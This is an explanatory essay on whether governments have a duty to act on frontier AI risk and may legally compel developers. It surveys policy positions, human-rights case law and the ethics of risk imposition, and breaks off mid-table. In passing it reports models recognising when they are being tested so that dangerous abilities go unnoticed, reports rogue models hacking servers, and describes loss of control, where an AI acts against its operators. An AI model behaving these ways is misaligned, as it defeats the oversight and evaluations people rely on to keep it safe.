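# Government Duty to Act on Frontier AI Risk and the Case For and Against Compelling AI Developers by Law

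## Frontier AI, its developers and the degrees of legal compulsion

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, using very large amounts of computing power. A developer is a company or other body that trains frontier models, as distinct from the many that only use them. Since about 2023, governments, researchers and the companies themselves have argued over whether the state must act on the dangers of these models and whether it may force developers to comply. The argument intensified in 2026, after what *Global tug of war over AI rules* (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026) describes as revelations of rogue models hacking servers.

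### Who builds frontier models

These models are called "general-purpose" to distinguish them from programs that do one job, such as a chess engine or a spam filter. Developers train them rather than writing their behaviour by hand. The developer runs enormous quantities of text, images and other data through a neural network, and an automatic process adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections, until the output is useful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

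A model's abilities come out of training, so its developer can't list them all in advance. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early policy definition that allows for this. It counted models as frontier if they *could* have abilities dangerous to public safety, because most of the precautions it proposed have to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous.

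The need for computing power keeps the number of frontier AI developers small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity of five American developers at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are loose, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. OpenAI's chips drew 1.9 gigawatts, roughly as much as 1.5 million American homes.

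A company can hardly run an operation of that size in secret. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a government could find or restrain them through those firms. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten frontier firms in the United States. Epoch AI's figures omit the leading Chinese developers, though its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) treats them as globally competitive with fewer resources.

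This group is harder to define in law than to identify informally. SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That September, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding but, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, almost certainly fell below that threshold. They prefer to define the group by features of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research.

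Any fixed legal threshold also becomes less effective over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. A few developers may still control the newest models while many others gain the ability to build something equally dangerous. Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterward.

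People concerned about frontier AI usually worry about one of three dangers. The most familiar is misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm, such as attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence up to December 2025 and judged that the systems they examined lacked the abilities this would require. They also found that experts disagreed widely about the future, with some calling the scenario implausible and others thinking human extinction possible.

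Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many developers say they aim to build something like it, and the fear is that people could not correct a mistake in a system so much more capable than they are. Catastrophic risk is the usual term for any danger from AI that carries a chance of mass death or comparably large damage, up to human extinction.

### Three separate questions

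Whether a government must act on these dangers, whether it may coerce developers, and whether coercion would work are separate questions. People who argue about AI law often shift from one to another, and an everyday example shows why they shouldn't.

Suppose engineers warn a town council that the river may flood. The council has a duty to act, and it might raise the embankment, print maps of the safe routes and send people door to door to ask residents to leave. If those measures protect everyone well enough, the council has done its duty without forcing anyone. Whether it may remove a householder who refuses to go is a separate question. Someone could think the council negligent for ignoring the warning and still deny it that power. Even if the council has the power, an evacuation order would do more harm than good if the only bridge out is already under water.

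Governments have already acted on AI by providing information, as the council does when it prints maps. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, world leaders commissioned the report that Bengio chairs. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. The report contains no policy recommendations and compels no one. A state could do much more without legal compulsion, such as paying for safety research, testing models with the developers' consent and publicly pressing companies to slow down. If such steps reduced the danger enough, they would fulfil a duty to protect people (an obligation to take reasonable steps against serious threats to their lives). If they didn't, the duty would still leave open which further step is reasonable.

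A state can also be permitted to act without having a duty to. Most people would allow a state to tax sugary drinks, for example, without thinking it obliged to. And a person can be certain that a state has both the duty and the permission to act while thinking a particular measure futile. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing campaigner against superintelligence, argues that it would kill everyone and that the law should forbid it. Yet when supporters of a national ban on new data centres asked his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre in another country.

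### The scale of compulsion

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a developer that no court or agency can enforce as law. Legal compulsion begins when the state backs a requirement with a penalty, an order or, as a last resort, physical force. The measures under discussion, roughly from mildest to most extreme, are as follows.

| Measure | What the state does | Everyday parallel |
|---|---|---|
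| Liability after harm | A court makes the developer pay for damage its model has caused | A manufacturer compensates someone whom its faulty ladder injured |
| Required disclosure | The law obliges the developer to report its safety plans, test results or accidents | Food labels |
| Fines | A regulator charges the developer for breaking a rule, even if nobody came to harm | A speeding ticket |
| Prior approval (licensing) | The developer must wait for a public authority's permission to train or release a model | Drug approval |
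| Shutdown order | An official orders the developer to switch off, restrict or stop developing a particular model | Grounding an aircraft type after a crash |
| Prohibition | The law forbids a whole class of system, whoever builds it | A ban on asbestos in buildings |
| Seizure and arrest | Police take the equipment and detain people who defy the law | A raid on an illegal drug laboratory |
| Military action abroad | Armed forces disable a facility that another country refuses to close | A navy boarding a ship that smuggles weapons |

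The order is only approximate. Liability comes first because it leaves the developer free to choose its own precautions, but one large award of damages could ruin a company that could easily have paid a fine. The measures also differ in timing. Liability applies only after someone is hurt, whereas prior approval applies before a model is released to the public. That appeals to people who fear harms too large for any company to repay, and irritates people who think most models are harmless.

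Real proposals tend to mix these measures. SB 1047 combined disclosure with liability. Developers would have had to file safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general could have sued for damages if they failed. The bill did not create a licensing scheme. According to Chee and colleagues, American lawmakers were debating a mandatory "kill switch" in September 2026. This is an unusual case because it would oblige developers to prepare for a shutdown order that might never come.

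Even the mildest of these requirements is backed by the harsher ones. Yudkowsky opens his essay with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that the state fines people who don't pay their taxes, jails those who don't pay the fine and shoots those who try to escape. An AI company that ignored a disclosure rule, then the fine, then the court order would eventually face the police.

Yudkowsky accepts this, but he distinguishes lawful force from unpredictable violence. A state uses lawful force under public rules, so people can learn the rules in advance and avoid the force by complying. A strict libertarian will reply that predictable coercion is still coercion. Yudkowsky partly agrees, since he grants that a predictable law can still be terribly unjust. His distinction explains why a fine differs from extortion, but it can't show that any given fine is deserved. A reason good enough to require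 a report may also fall well short of justifying an arrest.

### The main positions

Advocates of a ban want the law to stop superintelligence before anyone builds it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement demanding a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists an unlikely mix of signatories, including Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon.

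Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an international agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while keeping today's safe applications available. They acknowledge that the halt would sacrifice benefits, end America's technological lead and create some new openings for authoritarian abuse. They reject the idea that a regulator could license superintelligence safely, arguing that nobody, including the regulator, knows how to make such a system share human values.

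Advocates of binding safety rules think development can continue if the state sets the conditions. Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation "an important first step" but insufficient without government standards, reporting duties and a means of enforcement, such as penalties or licences. They also warned against overregulation. Several of them worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the heads of some leading developers have since taken similar positions. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants government regulation as part of a coordinated slowdown, and that OpenAI, under Sam Altman, is pushing for mandatory national safety requirements.

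This camp rejects both a blanket stop and reliance on promises. Much of its programme depends on tests that can distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, but Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until release.

Supporters of self-regulation reject most or all legal compulsion, but they don't have to deny the danger. They claim that the companies can manage it, and Huamani describes tech leaders bristling at the suggestion that they could not ensure safety on their own. Supporters can point to the 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which explain how a developer will handle the risks of more capable models.

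Some of their allies argue instead that regulation could do harm. Critics in Revell (2026), *Top AI companies call for safety measures*, warn that it could stifle innovation, and Donald Trump warns that tighter safety rules could hand China an edge, as Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports. These objections would hold even if companies were poor guardians of safety. Bengio and colleagues give some reason to think they might be, since competition can push a developer to put speed ahead of caution.

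Sceptics of catastrophic risk dispute the size or nature of the threat. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They admit they can't be certain, and argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to behave like other technologies.

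They do want governments to act. Their sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), urges heavy public investment in resilience, meaning defences spread across society. It argues that trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is brittle because it depends entirely on a single chokepoint. It adds that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into the more onerous measures anyway.

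The camps partly overlap. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low and prefers to apply existing laws industry by industry. He doubts that a ban on self-improving AI would mean anything until someone defines the term, since it is unclear whether it would cover a developer using a coding agent to tidy up its training software. Yet he would support requiring developers to monitor their own AI agents for unauthorised activity and to report serious incidents, including those involving unreleased models.

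## Whether governments have a duty to protect people from AI risk

A government's duty to protect people may be moral, political or legal. A moral duty holds whether or not any law recognises it. A political duty comes with holding office, and voters and parliaments enforce it by removing those who neglect it. A legal duty exists only where a constitution, a statute, a treaty or past judgments create it, and a court can then rule that the government has broken it. If the town council in the flood example ignored its engineers, its members would have acted wrongly even if no law covered floods, and they would probably lose the next election. Whether a flooded householder could sue depends on the country's laws.

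Writers on AI don't always make clear whether they mean a duty that can be enforced in court. Patel, in *The Algorithm and the Republic*, holds that governments owe a "duty of care" to the people they govern, and that a legitimate government acts when a new power arises that can reshape how people live and work. Lawyers use the same phrase for an obligation that lets an injured person sue, but Patel means a principle of stewardship, which a citizen couldn't enforce in court.

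### The social-contract argument

The best-known moral argument for a duty to protect comes from the English philosophers Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), and John Locke, in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). Both imagined people living without a government, each relying on their own strength for safety, and asked why they would agree to obey one. The same argument can be applied to frontier AI.

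1. Without a state, people would be entitled to use force against anyone who endangered their lives.
2. They give up that entitlement, except in emergencies, and in return the state protects them.
3. A state therefore fails to keep its side of the bargain if it knows of a grave threat, could reduce it at reasonable cost, and leaves it unchecked.
4. Frontier AI poses a grave threat of this kind.
5. So the state must take reasonable steps against it.

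In practice, the second premise means that someone convinced that a data centre endangers her children may not break in and smash the machines. The police would arrest her, and most people would want them to. But this takes away the one means of defence she would have had without a state, so she can fairly ask what the state is doing to protect her children instead.

Hobbes gives the third premise less support than people often suppose. In his account, subjects make their agreement with one another, and the sovereign promises them nothing. The sovereign must look after the people's safety but answers only to God for it. Hobbes does say that subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them. Locke supports the premise better because he treats political power as a trust that the people can take back. He also held that a ruler can dissolve the government by neglecting the job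 and leaving the laws unenforced. But he meant a general collapse of law enforcement, which is a much larger failure than a gap in the regulation of one industry.

The oldest objection to basing a government's duty to protect people on a social contract is that nobody agreed to one. Locke replied that people consent tacitly, for instance by using the roads, but David Hume pointed out in 1748 that a poor man who can't afford to leave a country has hardly consented by staying. The duty can be justified without a contract. A state that forbids people to defend themselves by force owes them protection because of that ban, whether or not they agreed to it. Even the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that a body that stops people from enforcing their own rights must compensate them, normally by protecting them.

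Most of the disagreement about AI concerns the fourth premise. A sceptic of catastrophic risk can accept the first three and conclude that the state must protect people from fraud and cyberattacks but has no special duty concerning superintelligence. Someone who thinks human extinction is likely will think the same premises justify demanding a ban.

The argument also covers only the people who live under a given state, which matters for a technology with worldwide effects. If a model from California helped someone start an epidemic in Kenya, the victims could not appeal to a bargain with the US government. They would need some other moral principle, or international law.

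### The Osman test

Europe has the most developed legal duty to protect people. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights interprets this as requiring states to safeguard lives as well as refrain from taking them.

The leading case, *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), concerned a London teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. After months of vandalism against the family's home, the teacher shot and wounded Ahmet and killed his father. The family argued that the police had missed several chances to stop him. The Court held that a state breaks its duty in such a case when all of the following are true:

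- the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a risk to life;
- the risk was real and immediate;
- it threatened an identified person or persons, through the criminal acts of someone else;
- the authorities failed to take measures within their powers that could reasonably have averted it.

The Osmans lost because the Court found no point at which the police should have realised that the family was in immediate danger. A psychiatrist had examined the teacher three times and found no mental illness, and no evidence tied him to the vandalism. The Court would not criticise officers for respecting the presumption of innocence, but it rejected the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard could breach the duty. As Police Human Rights Resources' *Van Colle v. The United Kingdom* records, the Court has since repeated that the duty must not place an "impossible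 or disproportionate burden" on the authorities.

This test is still hard to meet. *Failure to remove claims* (Deka Chambers, 2022) quotes the English judge Lord Phillips, who took "real and immediate" to mean "a very high degree of risk". He added that a much lower degree of risk is enough when the danger comes from something the authorities plan to do. On that view, a government that installed an unreliable frontier model in its own hospitals would be easier to hold responsible than one that only allowed a company to sell the model.

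Suppose a developer tells a government that its next model might help a novice make a biological weapon. Stoyanova, in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations*, notes that the Court consistently ties duties to act to what the authorities knew or ought to have known. That test should be easy to meet here. Governments commissioned the international report that Bengio chairs, which describes this danger, so they would struggle to claim they did not know about it.

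The rule's other elements fit AI risk badly. "Immediate" describes a threat from an armed man with a grudge better than one from a model that an unknown person might misuse next year. A loss of control, unlike misuse, might not involve a criminal. Nobody can name the victim in advance when the whole population is at risk. It seems perverse that a threat to one family should count for more in law than a threat to everyone. The rule makes sense for police officers, who can't guard the entire public around the clock, but legislators don't face that limit.

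The Court has since relaxed the requirement of an identified victim where the state controls access to something dangerous. In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), police had questioned a student about his online posts the day before he shot ten people dead at his college, and had let him keep his licensed pistol. The judges accepted that the police could not have known of an immediate threat to particular people. They still found Finland in breach, because taking the gun would have been a reasonable precaution. A model with dangerous abilities is more like the pistol than the student. But the Finnish police already had a legal power to take the weapon. Where a government has no comparable power over AI models, the first question is whether it should have created one.

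### Licensing and supervising dangerous activities

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) deals with that kind of failure. In 1993, a methane explosion at a rubbish tip beside an Istanbul slum killed 39 people, according to E-Law Resources' *Oneryildiz v Turkey*. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years before. The residents had built their homes without permission, but the Court pointed out that officials had tolerated the settlement for years and could have vented the gas at an affordable cost.

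The judgment applies to any activity, public or private, that may put lives at stake, and above all to inherently dangerous industrial activities. For these activities, a state's primary duty is to create laws and an administration that effectively deter threats to life. The rules must cover the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of the activity. They must also compel the people in charge to take practical precautions, and the public must be able to learn about the danger.

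Of the European cases, this one is the closest match for a frontier developer. The victims were people who happened to live near the tip, and the state's duty began long before the explosion. A state could supervise AI developers in similar ways, such as by inspecting their security or requiring them to report accidents. The comparison has practical relevance in the UK, which is bound by the Convention and where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

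It is much less clear whether developing frontier AI is dangerous by its nature. A chemist can explain why rotting waste gives off methane and how much methane is enough to cause an explosion. Nobody can explain the danger of a frontier model in the same way, and most of what people do with these models, such as drafting emails and fixing software, threatens no one's life. A defender of the analogy can answer that the Court wanted rules suited to the level of potential risk, so a moderate or uncertain danger would call for lighter rules, and only a negligible one would call for none.

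A government can often fulfil a duty to protect without forcing anyone to do anything, as the flood example showed. Under *Öneryıldız*, however, if an activity is classified as dangerous in the Court's sense, the state must impose binding rules on the people who run it, and publishing advice or asking for voluntary commitments will not be enough. The word "licensing" in the judgment needn't mean that every model requires prior approval, because the Court leaves states considerable freedom in designing their rules.

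### Diffuse risks and due diligence

Some dangers, unlike a gunman or a rubbish tip, have many sources and threaten everyone to some degree. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on what states owe people in such a case. An association of older Swiss women and four individuals had complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. According to the Court's *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024), sixteen of the seventeen judges found a violation of Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life. All seventeen found that the Swiss courts had wrongly denied the association a proper hearing.

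The European Court of Human Rights' decision on who could bring the case mattered as much as the result. According to the summary that heads *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), individuals must meet an "especially high threshold" to have standing, meaning the right to bring the case. The four women did not meet it, but the association had standing. The judges wanted to make protection effective without letting any citizen sue over any public policy.

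The judgment changed the law on diffuse risk. Switzerland could not escape responsibility by pointing to its small share of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The Court asked only whether reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm. It required states to set targets and a timetable, keep them up to date and act in good time. Switzerland had not calculated how much it could still emit, and had missed its earlier targets. The judges also suggested a looser reading of "immediate" for climate cases, under which the threat to life must be serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, with some closeness in time. They did not need to apply it because they decided the case under Article 8 rather than Article 2.

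An association worried about superintelligence could use much of this reasoning. It would not have to name a future victim, and a government couldn't excuse itself by saying that most frontier developers are abroad. But the Court designed these rules for climate change and warned against carrying principles from one setting to another. The Court could also rely on decades of measurements, a strong scientific consensus and Switzerland's own targets, whereas the international AI report found that experts disagree widely about loss of control. AI also has no equivalent of a national emissions budget. The closest is a limit on computing power, which would need regular tightening.

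In a July 2025 advisory opinion on what states owe one another over climate change, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, held unanimously that every state must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. Due diligence means making the effort one can reasonably expect of a state, given the size of the danger, the available science and the state's means. The duty concerns conduct, so a careful state does not break it merely because harm occurs, but a state can break it by failing to regulate private companies under its control. The judges called for a stringent standard because the threat is so serious, and said that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage.

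This helps the hypothetical victims in Kenya, since the duty applies across borders. It would also require the most from the countries most able to act, which for frontier AI are the United States and China. The opinion isn't binding, however, and the main difficulty in applying it to AI is that it concerns the environment and rests partly on climate treaties. International law does have an older and broader rule that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights, but lawyers disagree about how far it applies beyond the familiar cases.

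Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that company leaders' warnings about AI demand urgent international efforts to regulate it. Those warnings also matter under existing due diligence law, because a government that has heard a product's makers call it dangerous knows enough that it must investigate, even if it ends up disagreeing with them.

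### The American rule

The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has no comparable constitutional duty. *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) concerned Joshua DeShaney, a four-year-old in Wisconsin. County social workers received repeated reports that his father was beating him and once took him into temporary custody, but they returned him to his father, who later beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage.

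Joshua and his mother relied on the constitutional clause that forbids a state to deprive anyone of life or liberty without due process of law. The Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the clause restrains the state's own actions and does not guarantee a minimum level of safety from private violence. A duty arises when the state holds someone in custody, because a prisoner can't look after himself. Many lower courts also recognise one when officials create the danger or make it worse. Justice Brennan argued in dissent that the county had done more than stand by. It had set up a child protection agency, so neighbours and teachers reported their fears there and assumed they had done their part.

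*DeShaney* leaves little room for a lawsuit demanding federal AI rules. The social workers in that case knew about a particular child and a particular abuser, and the Court still found no constitutional duty to protect the child. A plaintiff who feared harm from a future model would have a far weaker case. The exception for dangers that officials create might apply if an agency itself deployed a faulty model, but it would not cover a company's product on the open market.

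The ruling concerns only what a court can order under the Constitution. The majority said that the people of Wisconsin were free to make the state liable through ordinary legislation, and the judges did not claim that the county had behaved well. The ruling does not prevent Congress from regulating AI.

America also accepted an international duty to protect life when it ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, but it declared that the treaty's main provisions create no rights that people can enforce in American courts. The United Nations committee that monitors the covenant stated in 2018 that governments must take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life from private persons and companies. Some risks from frontier AI would probably qualify already, since a threat can be foreseeable without being immediate, but the committee can only criticise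 a government that ignores it.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe (2024), the human-rights body to which the Strasbourg court belongs, opened a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. It requires each party to apply the treaty's principles to its own public authorities. A party must also "address risks and impacts" from private companies' activities, but here it may choose between applying the same principles and taking "other appropriate measures".

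Parties must also have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks in proportion to their severity and probability. These include testing systems before their first use "where appropriate". An independent body must oversee compliance. The Council of Europe's treaty also covers moratoriums and bans, but it only requires a party to assess whether it needs one for uses of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

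The exclusions are the most important part of the treaty for a frontier developer. The treaty leaves out national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. People who fear loss of control worry a good deal about what a model might do inside a company before release, but a government could comply with the treaty and still pay little attention to that stage.

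Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the treaty's published drafts and found that negotiators had lowered the level of protection, partly by deciding to regulate private actors only indirectly. But she thinks general wording need not mean weaker obligations, and that the treaty's principles could guide the development of human-rights law. The treaty might therefore affect AI companies most through future judgments under the older European Convention on Human Rights.

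The AI convention isn't yet in force. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China. By October, only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to Overheid.nl's treaty record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU isn't a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

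The declarations on private companies also vary. Norway has promised to apply the treaty's principles to these companies and the EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine has opted for other measures.

### Whether American states must act if Congress does not

Because the federal government has no enforceable duty to protect people from AI risk, some American lawyers look to the states. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that unless Congress acts on AI, the states have both a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens' safety and well-being. Rubenstein, a law professor at the University of Kansas, published the essay in *Just Security*, an online journal of law and security policy.

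American constitutional history favours the idea that states share this duty. The federal government has only the powers that the constitution lists, whereas states have a general power to legislate for health and safety, which they use to license doctors and inspect restaurants. If protection is what people get in return for obedience, states have always supplied much of it, and a threat to their residents is just as serious when Congress is deadlocked. In an argument quoted in *Call for State Regulation of AI*, Rubenstein adds that decentralised government is "more resilient to regulatory capture and institutional failure". Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or its rules come to serve the firms it is meant to oversee. A company would have to capture many state governments to gain what it could get from Congress alone.

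Nobody has a duty to do what they can't do, so under Rubenstein's principle, a few states have a greater duty than the rest. California could inspect the developers headquartered there. Kansas could make a developer liable for harm to Kansans, or prepare its hospitals and power grid for attacks, but it has little control over how a company in San Francisco trains a model.

Those few states would then be making rules for the whole country. An essay in Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, objects that states are equals under the constitution, so none may use its economic weight to make people elsewhere live by its preferences. The Supreme Court does allow state laws to have some effect beyond the state's borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the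 pork came from other states. The essay argues that many of the AI bills now before state legislatures fall outside this allowance.

The objection has some force, because a developer in Texas has no vote in California. But Californians whom the developer's model might injure are equally unrepresented in Texas, and if Congress doesn't act, no legislature that represents both sides will settle the matter. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) call for decisive action by Congress because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Rubenstein's claim is compatible with that, since the duty he describes depends on Congress failing to act.

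### Objections to a duty

Some critics accept the duty but think it proves very little, because it leaves the choice of means open. The European cases largely support this view. In the Swiss climate case, the Court gave governments much more freedom over how to reach the goal than over whether to pursue it. Either licensing or Narayanan and Kapoor's programme of public investment in resilience could be a sincere attempt to fulfil a duty to protect.

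A government's freedom to choose its measures has limits. It must choose ones with a real prospect of working, and consider others if the mild ones fail. It also can't choose to do nothing. A state that has never examined the danger, asked developers for information or planned for an accident would not meet this standard.

Another objection is that governments owe people more than safety. The Tech Policy Press commentary *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act* traces an obligation to promote the general welfare back to eighteenth-century colonial officials, and argues that it now includes spreading the beneficial uses of AI. Hobbes would have agreed in part, because he took the safety of the people to include both survival and "all other contentments of life" that they gain through lawful work. Growth can also save lives. If AI speeds up the search for a cancer treatment,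 a rule that delays the treatment by a year also has victims, who are as hard to identify as those of a future catastrophe.

The objection from liberty is that hurried laws damage freedom and equal justice, which outlast any one technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law "must not chase" technology, however fast it moves, and presents legal restraint as a way to preserve both. Courts take a similar concern seriously, as in *Osman*, where the judges insisted that the police respect a suspect's rights even while trying to save lives.

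These considerations can justify rejecting a particular measure, but they don't remove a government's duty to protect people, just as the value of cheap travel doesn't remove its responsibility for air safety. Their weight depends on what is at stake. A small risk of moderate harm may well be worth accepting for better medicine. A serious chance of human extinction is much harder to justify this way, because extinction would also kill the people the medicine was meant to help.

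The most practical objection is that judges are poor at assessing speculative risks. They hear one dispute at a time, usually after the harm, and depend on the experts the parties bring. In the Swiss climate case, the Court had established science to rely on, but Judge Eicke, who dissented on the main question, still thought the majority had exceeded the Court's proper role. Switzerland's parliament then declared that the country was already doing enough, which shows how little a court can do when elected politicians resist.

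AI would be harder for judges than climate change, since the evidence is newer and the experts are more divided. But a court can review how a government reached its decision without having to estimate the chance of disaster. It can ask whether officials studied the risk, consulted independent experts, published their reasons and revisited the rules as models improved. Judges already review decisions about power stations and medicines this way. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, notes that disagreement among experts makes delay tempting, but that delay also carries risks. A government that chose to wait could defend its choice if it had considered the risks of delay first.

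## Whether developers may impose risk on people who have not agreed to it

Even a town council with a duty to protect people from a flood might have no right to remove a householder who refuses to leave, partly because he endangers mainly himself. Frontier developers, if their critics are right, endanger everyone else. Philosophers call this risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. It is the basis of a common argument for compelling developers:

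1. Frontier developers expose everyone to a chance of grave harm.
2. Most of the people exposed have not agreed to this.
3. Exposing people to such a risk wrongs them, unless they have agreed to it or there is an adequate justification.
4. The state may use legal compulsion to prevent serious wrongs.
5. So the state may compel developers to remove or reduce the risk, unless they can justify it.

The conclusion is conditional, so someone could accept all four premises and still side with the developers by arguing that the prospect of curing diseases is enough to justify the risk.

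### The harm principle

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of the fourth premise in *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle allows society to use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and never merely for that person's own good. Mill applied the principle to "a definite risk of damage" as well as to damage itself, so it allows the state to act before anyone is harmed.

Mill meant the principle as a limit on power, and he thought harm to others was necessary to justify compulsion but not always enough. Someone who wins a competitive examination harms the losers, and society rightly allows it. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model outperforms human translators may cost them their incomes without wronging them. The argument above concerns harms of another kind, such as an epidemic. Sceptics of catastrophic risk can also argue from the word "definite" that nobody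 has yet described loss of control precisely enough to meet Mill's standard.

Even people who want the smallest possible state usually accept the fourth premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick held late in his career that a society may compel people to do no more than respect negative rights, which are rights against interference, such as the right not to be attacked or robbed. A libertarian of this kind will therefore ask whether exposing someone to a risk violates such a right. Anarchists deny that the state has any special authority to intervene. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's defence of even a minimal state fails at every step. But anarchists still have to explain who may stop a dangerous developer if the state may not, and the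 obvious alternative is the people in danger, acting on their own.

### Exposure and agreement

The first premise claims only that there is a chance of grave harm. How large the chance is and how much evidence of it a government needs are separate questions. Developers may sincerely believe that their models are safe, but other people don't have to stake their lives on that belief. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of checking a revolver and finding it empty. He would say he knew it was unloaded, but he could reasonably refuse to let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger. The possibility of error is a reason to want more certainty as the stakes rise, though not a reason to refuse everything, since experts can be wrong about anything.

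Some critics say that developers don't believe their own models are safe. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 accused it of "gambling with our lives" and claimed that people building the technology earnestly believe it could kill everyone. If that is true, it doesn't make the risk larger, but it does make the developers' conduct worse, because knowingly risking other people's lives is reckless rather than merely mistaken.

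The second premise is hard to deny. A customer who accepts a chatbot's terms of service agrees only for herself, and she probably does not agree to a risk of human extinction. Her neighbour, who has never used a chatbot, has agreed to nothing but would be exposed to the same epidemic. Nor could the neighbour avoid the risk by moving, as people who dislike living near a reactor can at least try to do.

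### Driving, reactors, viruses and Russian roulette

The argument depends most on its third premise, and familiar cases show when people think a risk needs to be stopped. Drivers endanger pedestrians every day. A private company that runs a nuclear plant endangers the region around it, and a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses could start an epidemic anywhere. Suppose also that a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger. He loads one of six chambers and pulls the trigger, but the gun doesn't fire, and he leaves without the stranger ever finding out.

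| Case | Worst realistic outcome | Do those exposed impose a similar risk in return? | Do they benefit? | Can those responsible compensate them? | Public rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | A few deaths per crash | Mostly | Yes | Partly, through insurance | Licences, speed limits, drink-driving laws |
| Private nuclear plant | A contaminated region | No | Yes, but neighbours bear most of the risk | Partly | Licensing and inspection |
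| Virus laboratory | A worldwide epidemic | No | Perhaps, through vaccines | Hardly at all | Containment rules and inspection |
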